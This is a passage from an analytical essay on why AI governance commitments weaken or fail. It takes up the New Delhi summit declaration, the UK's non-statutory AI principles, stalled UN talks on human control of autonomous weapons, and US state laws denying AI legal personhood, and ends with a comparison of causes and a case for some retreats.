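Both countries joined more than 80 others in endorsing the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI and relies on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States therefore seems to have signed because the declaration committed it to less, not because its policy had changed. For anyone counting adoptions, a refusal like the one in Paris may be better evidence of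 a government's position than a signature like the one in New Delhi.

### A principle stays soft: the United Kingdom

In March 2023 the British government published five principles for regulators to apply in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. It chose not to put them in a statute. It expected to place a legal duty on regulators later to consider them, but never did. The Labour government elected in 2024 said it would legislate on the most powerful models, but had not introduced a dedicated AI bill by September 2026.

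On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, and strong penalties. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The report describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators but none that coordinates the others. It also finds that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify the risks.

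Regulators could use their existing powers to apply the principles, but not where those powers were unsuitable or didn't cover the developer responsible. The government also had little reason to change course, because it presented the approach as good for growth, and principles such as fairness and safety are hard to oppose. The Joint Committee on Human Rights doesn't dispute that AI can bring growth, but says government policy has focused on this benefit. Ministers had two months to respond to the committee's report, and even if they agree with it, a bill will have to compete for parliamentary time.

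### Talks without a treaty: human control of weapons

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe its demand that people keep control over weapons that can select and attack targets. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that supporters of the landmine ban had bypassed. In 2019 the convention's expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons.

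The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russia has consistently opposed a treaty, and the United States has preferred non-binding rules. Governments also disagree about what human control requires, such as whether a person must approve each target or a commander need only limit where and for how long a weapon operates. American policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and more recent drafts in the expert group have used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Such wording is typical of creative resistance, because it lets governments accept that people should have a role without defining it.

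In the UN General Assembly, where no government has a veto, the disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to five in November 2025. The United States, which had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, joined Russia in voting against. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but there is still none. The expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to agree on what an instrument should contain.

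Far more than a third of states support action, so this case is evidence against treating that threshold as a reliable sign of a cascade. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as the landmine campaign did. But a treaty without the countries developing the most advanced weapons would be much less effective, and a government that fears a rival's faster weapons has a strong reason to stay out.

### A counter-norm: no personhood for AI or animals

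Opponents can also write the status quo into law before anyone has changed it. In 2022 Idaho passed a law under which AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising legal personhood in a longer list of entities, including bodies of water and plants. In 2025, legislators in Ohio and Missouri introduced bills that would also declare AI systems non-sentient. Ohio's bill would stop AI from marrying or owning property.

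A legal person can hold rights and go to court. American law treats companies as legal persons, but not animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has asked courts to recognise particular animals as legal persons. New York's highest court rejected its case for an elephant named Happy in June 2022, by five votes to two. A single favourable judgment would give campaigners a precedent. Laws like Idaho's are meant to prevent this, so a campaigner there would first have to persuade the legislature to repeal the statute.

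The Idaho and Utah statutes don't directly conflict with Serbia's clause on animals, because a government can require AI to respect animals' wellbeing without letting animals sue. Both states still ban animal cruelty. But the statutes make it harder to give animals their own legal representative, and listing animals with AI and inanimate objects suggests that the claims of all three are equally far-fetched.

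There is also a serious argument for denying personhood to AI, though it doesn't apply to animals. If a company could treat its software as a separate legal person, it might try to make the software liable for harm and avoid paying the victims. Ohio's bill addresses this by keeping responsibility with the people and companies that own or use the system.

### Comparing the causes

The table rates how much each factor contributed, as far as the public record allows.

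| Case | Cost to industry | Rivalry between states | Precision of wording | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIDA | Uncertain, because later regulations would have set the scope | Minor | Low on which systems it covered | Change of leader but not of party |
| US order | Limited to a few developers for the reporting duty | Important, mainly with China | High for the reporting duty | Decisive |
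| EU high-risk rules | High | Some, over competitiveness | High, but without the technical standards | Not a factor |
| Paris statement | None directly | Important | Low | Important for the US |
| UK principles | Low while voluntary | Some, to attract AI companies | Low | Two changes of prime minister, neither of which made them law |
| Human control of weapons | Falls mainly on armed forces and their suppliers | Decisive | Low and disputed | Changed the American vote |

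A change of government was decisive only in the United States, where the commitment rested on an executive order. In Britain, the principles survived a change of governing party and a further change of prime minister, partly because keeping them required no action. A commitment's legal form therefore affects how easily it can be changed or withdrawn. The EU took about eight months to change the dates in a statute, which required agreement between its Parliament and its member governments, and most of the duties survived.

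Cost to industry mattered most when a precise duty was about to apply. Companies had little reason to fight the EU's 2019 guidelines but a strong reason to fight a deadline. Panke and Petersohn predict that precise norms disappear when their surroundings change, but here legislators could postpone the duties instead of abolishing them. Precise duties may last longer than the theory suggests if lawmakers can delay them.

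Vague wording protected commitments from criticism but left them weak. Hardly anyone opposes fairness, and most governments accept that people should have some kind of control over weapons. Disagreement starts when somebody proposes a definition. More precise wording might have helped AIDA, since companies and campaigners could then have argued about known duties. It would help much less with autonomous weapons, because the main obstacle is that governments don't trust their rivals to comply.

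These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often each factor matters. Some duties have succeeded despite costs and rivalry. For example, China and California both require AI companies to mark synthetic content, even though China and the United States are rivals. Low cost and clear wording probably helped, but a proper test would need a larger set of commitments, chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

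### When a retreat corrects a bad rule

A withdrawal is a defeat only if the original commitment was a good one. Bloomfield warns against assuming that it was, and argues that resistance can sometimes be "enlightened". There are reasonable arguments for several of the retreats on AI.

The case for the EU's delay is the strongest. Without standards, each company would have had to decide what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight, and national authorities might have reached different answers. Small firms often can't afford the lawyers that large firms use to manage that uncertainty. The weaker duty on staff training has a similar justification, since the EU found the original duty particularly burdensome for smaller businesses.

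AIDA's supporters also recognised its faults. It left its most important term undefined and gave much of the enforcement to the minister responsible for promoting the industry. Its failure gave the government time to consult. Faveri and colleagues report that in 2025 the government set up a task force and asked for public comments on a new strategy. McInnes Cooper considers it inevitable that a future government will try again to regulate AI by law. If a better law follows, the delay will have been worthwhile, but Canadians have meanwhile gone without the protection even a flawed act might have given.

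A government's case for delaying or withdrawing a commitment is less convincing when its changes go beyond the fault it has identified. Late standards justify a later start for the EU's duties, but not letting companies sell unchanged models indefinitely without meeting those duties. Trump's order of January 2025 described existing policies as barriers to innovation, yet his administration kept several of the safeguards for federal agencies, which suggests that at least some of Biden's cancelled order was workable.

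December 2027 will provide a clearer test of why the EU delayed the duties. If the standards are ready and legislators postpone the duties again, cost to industry will be a better explanation than technical problems. If the duties start on time, the Digital Omnibus will look much more like a correction, although systems that companies sold before the deadline will remain largely outside the rules.
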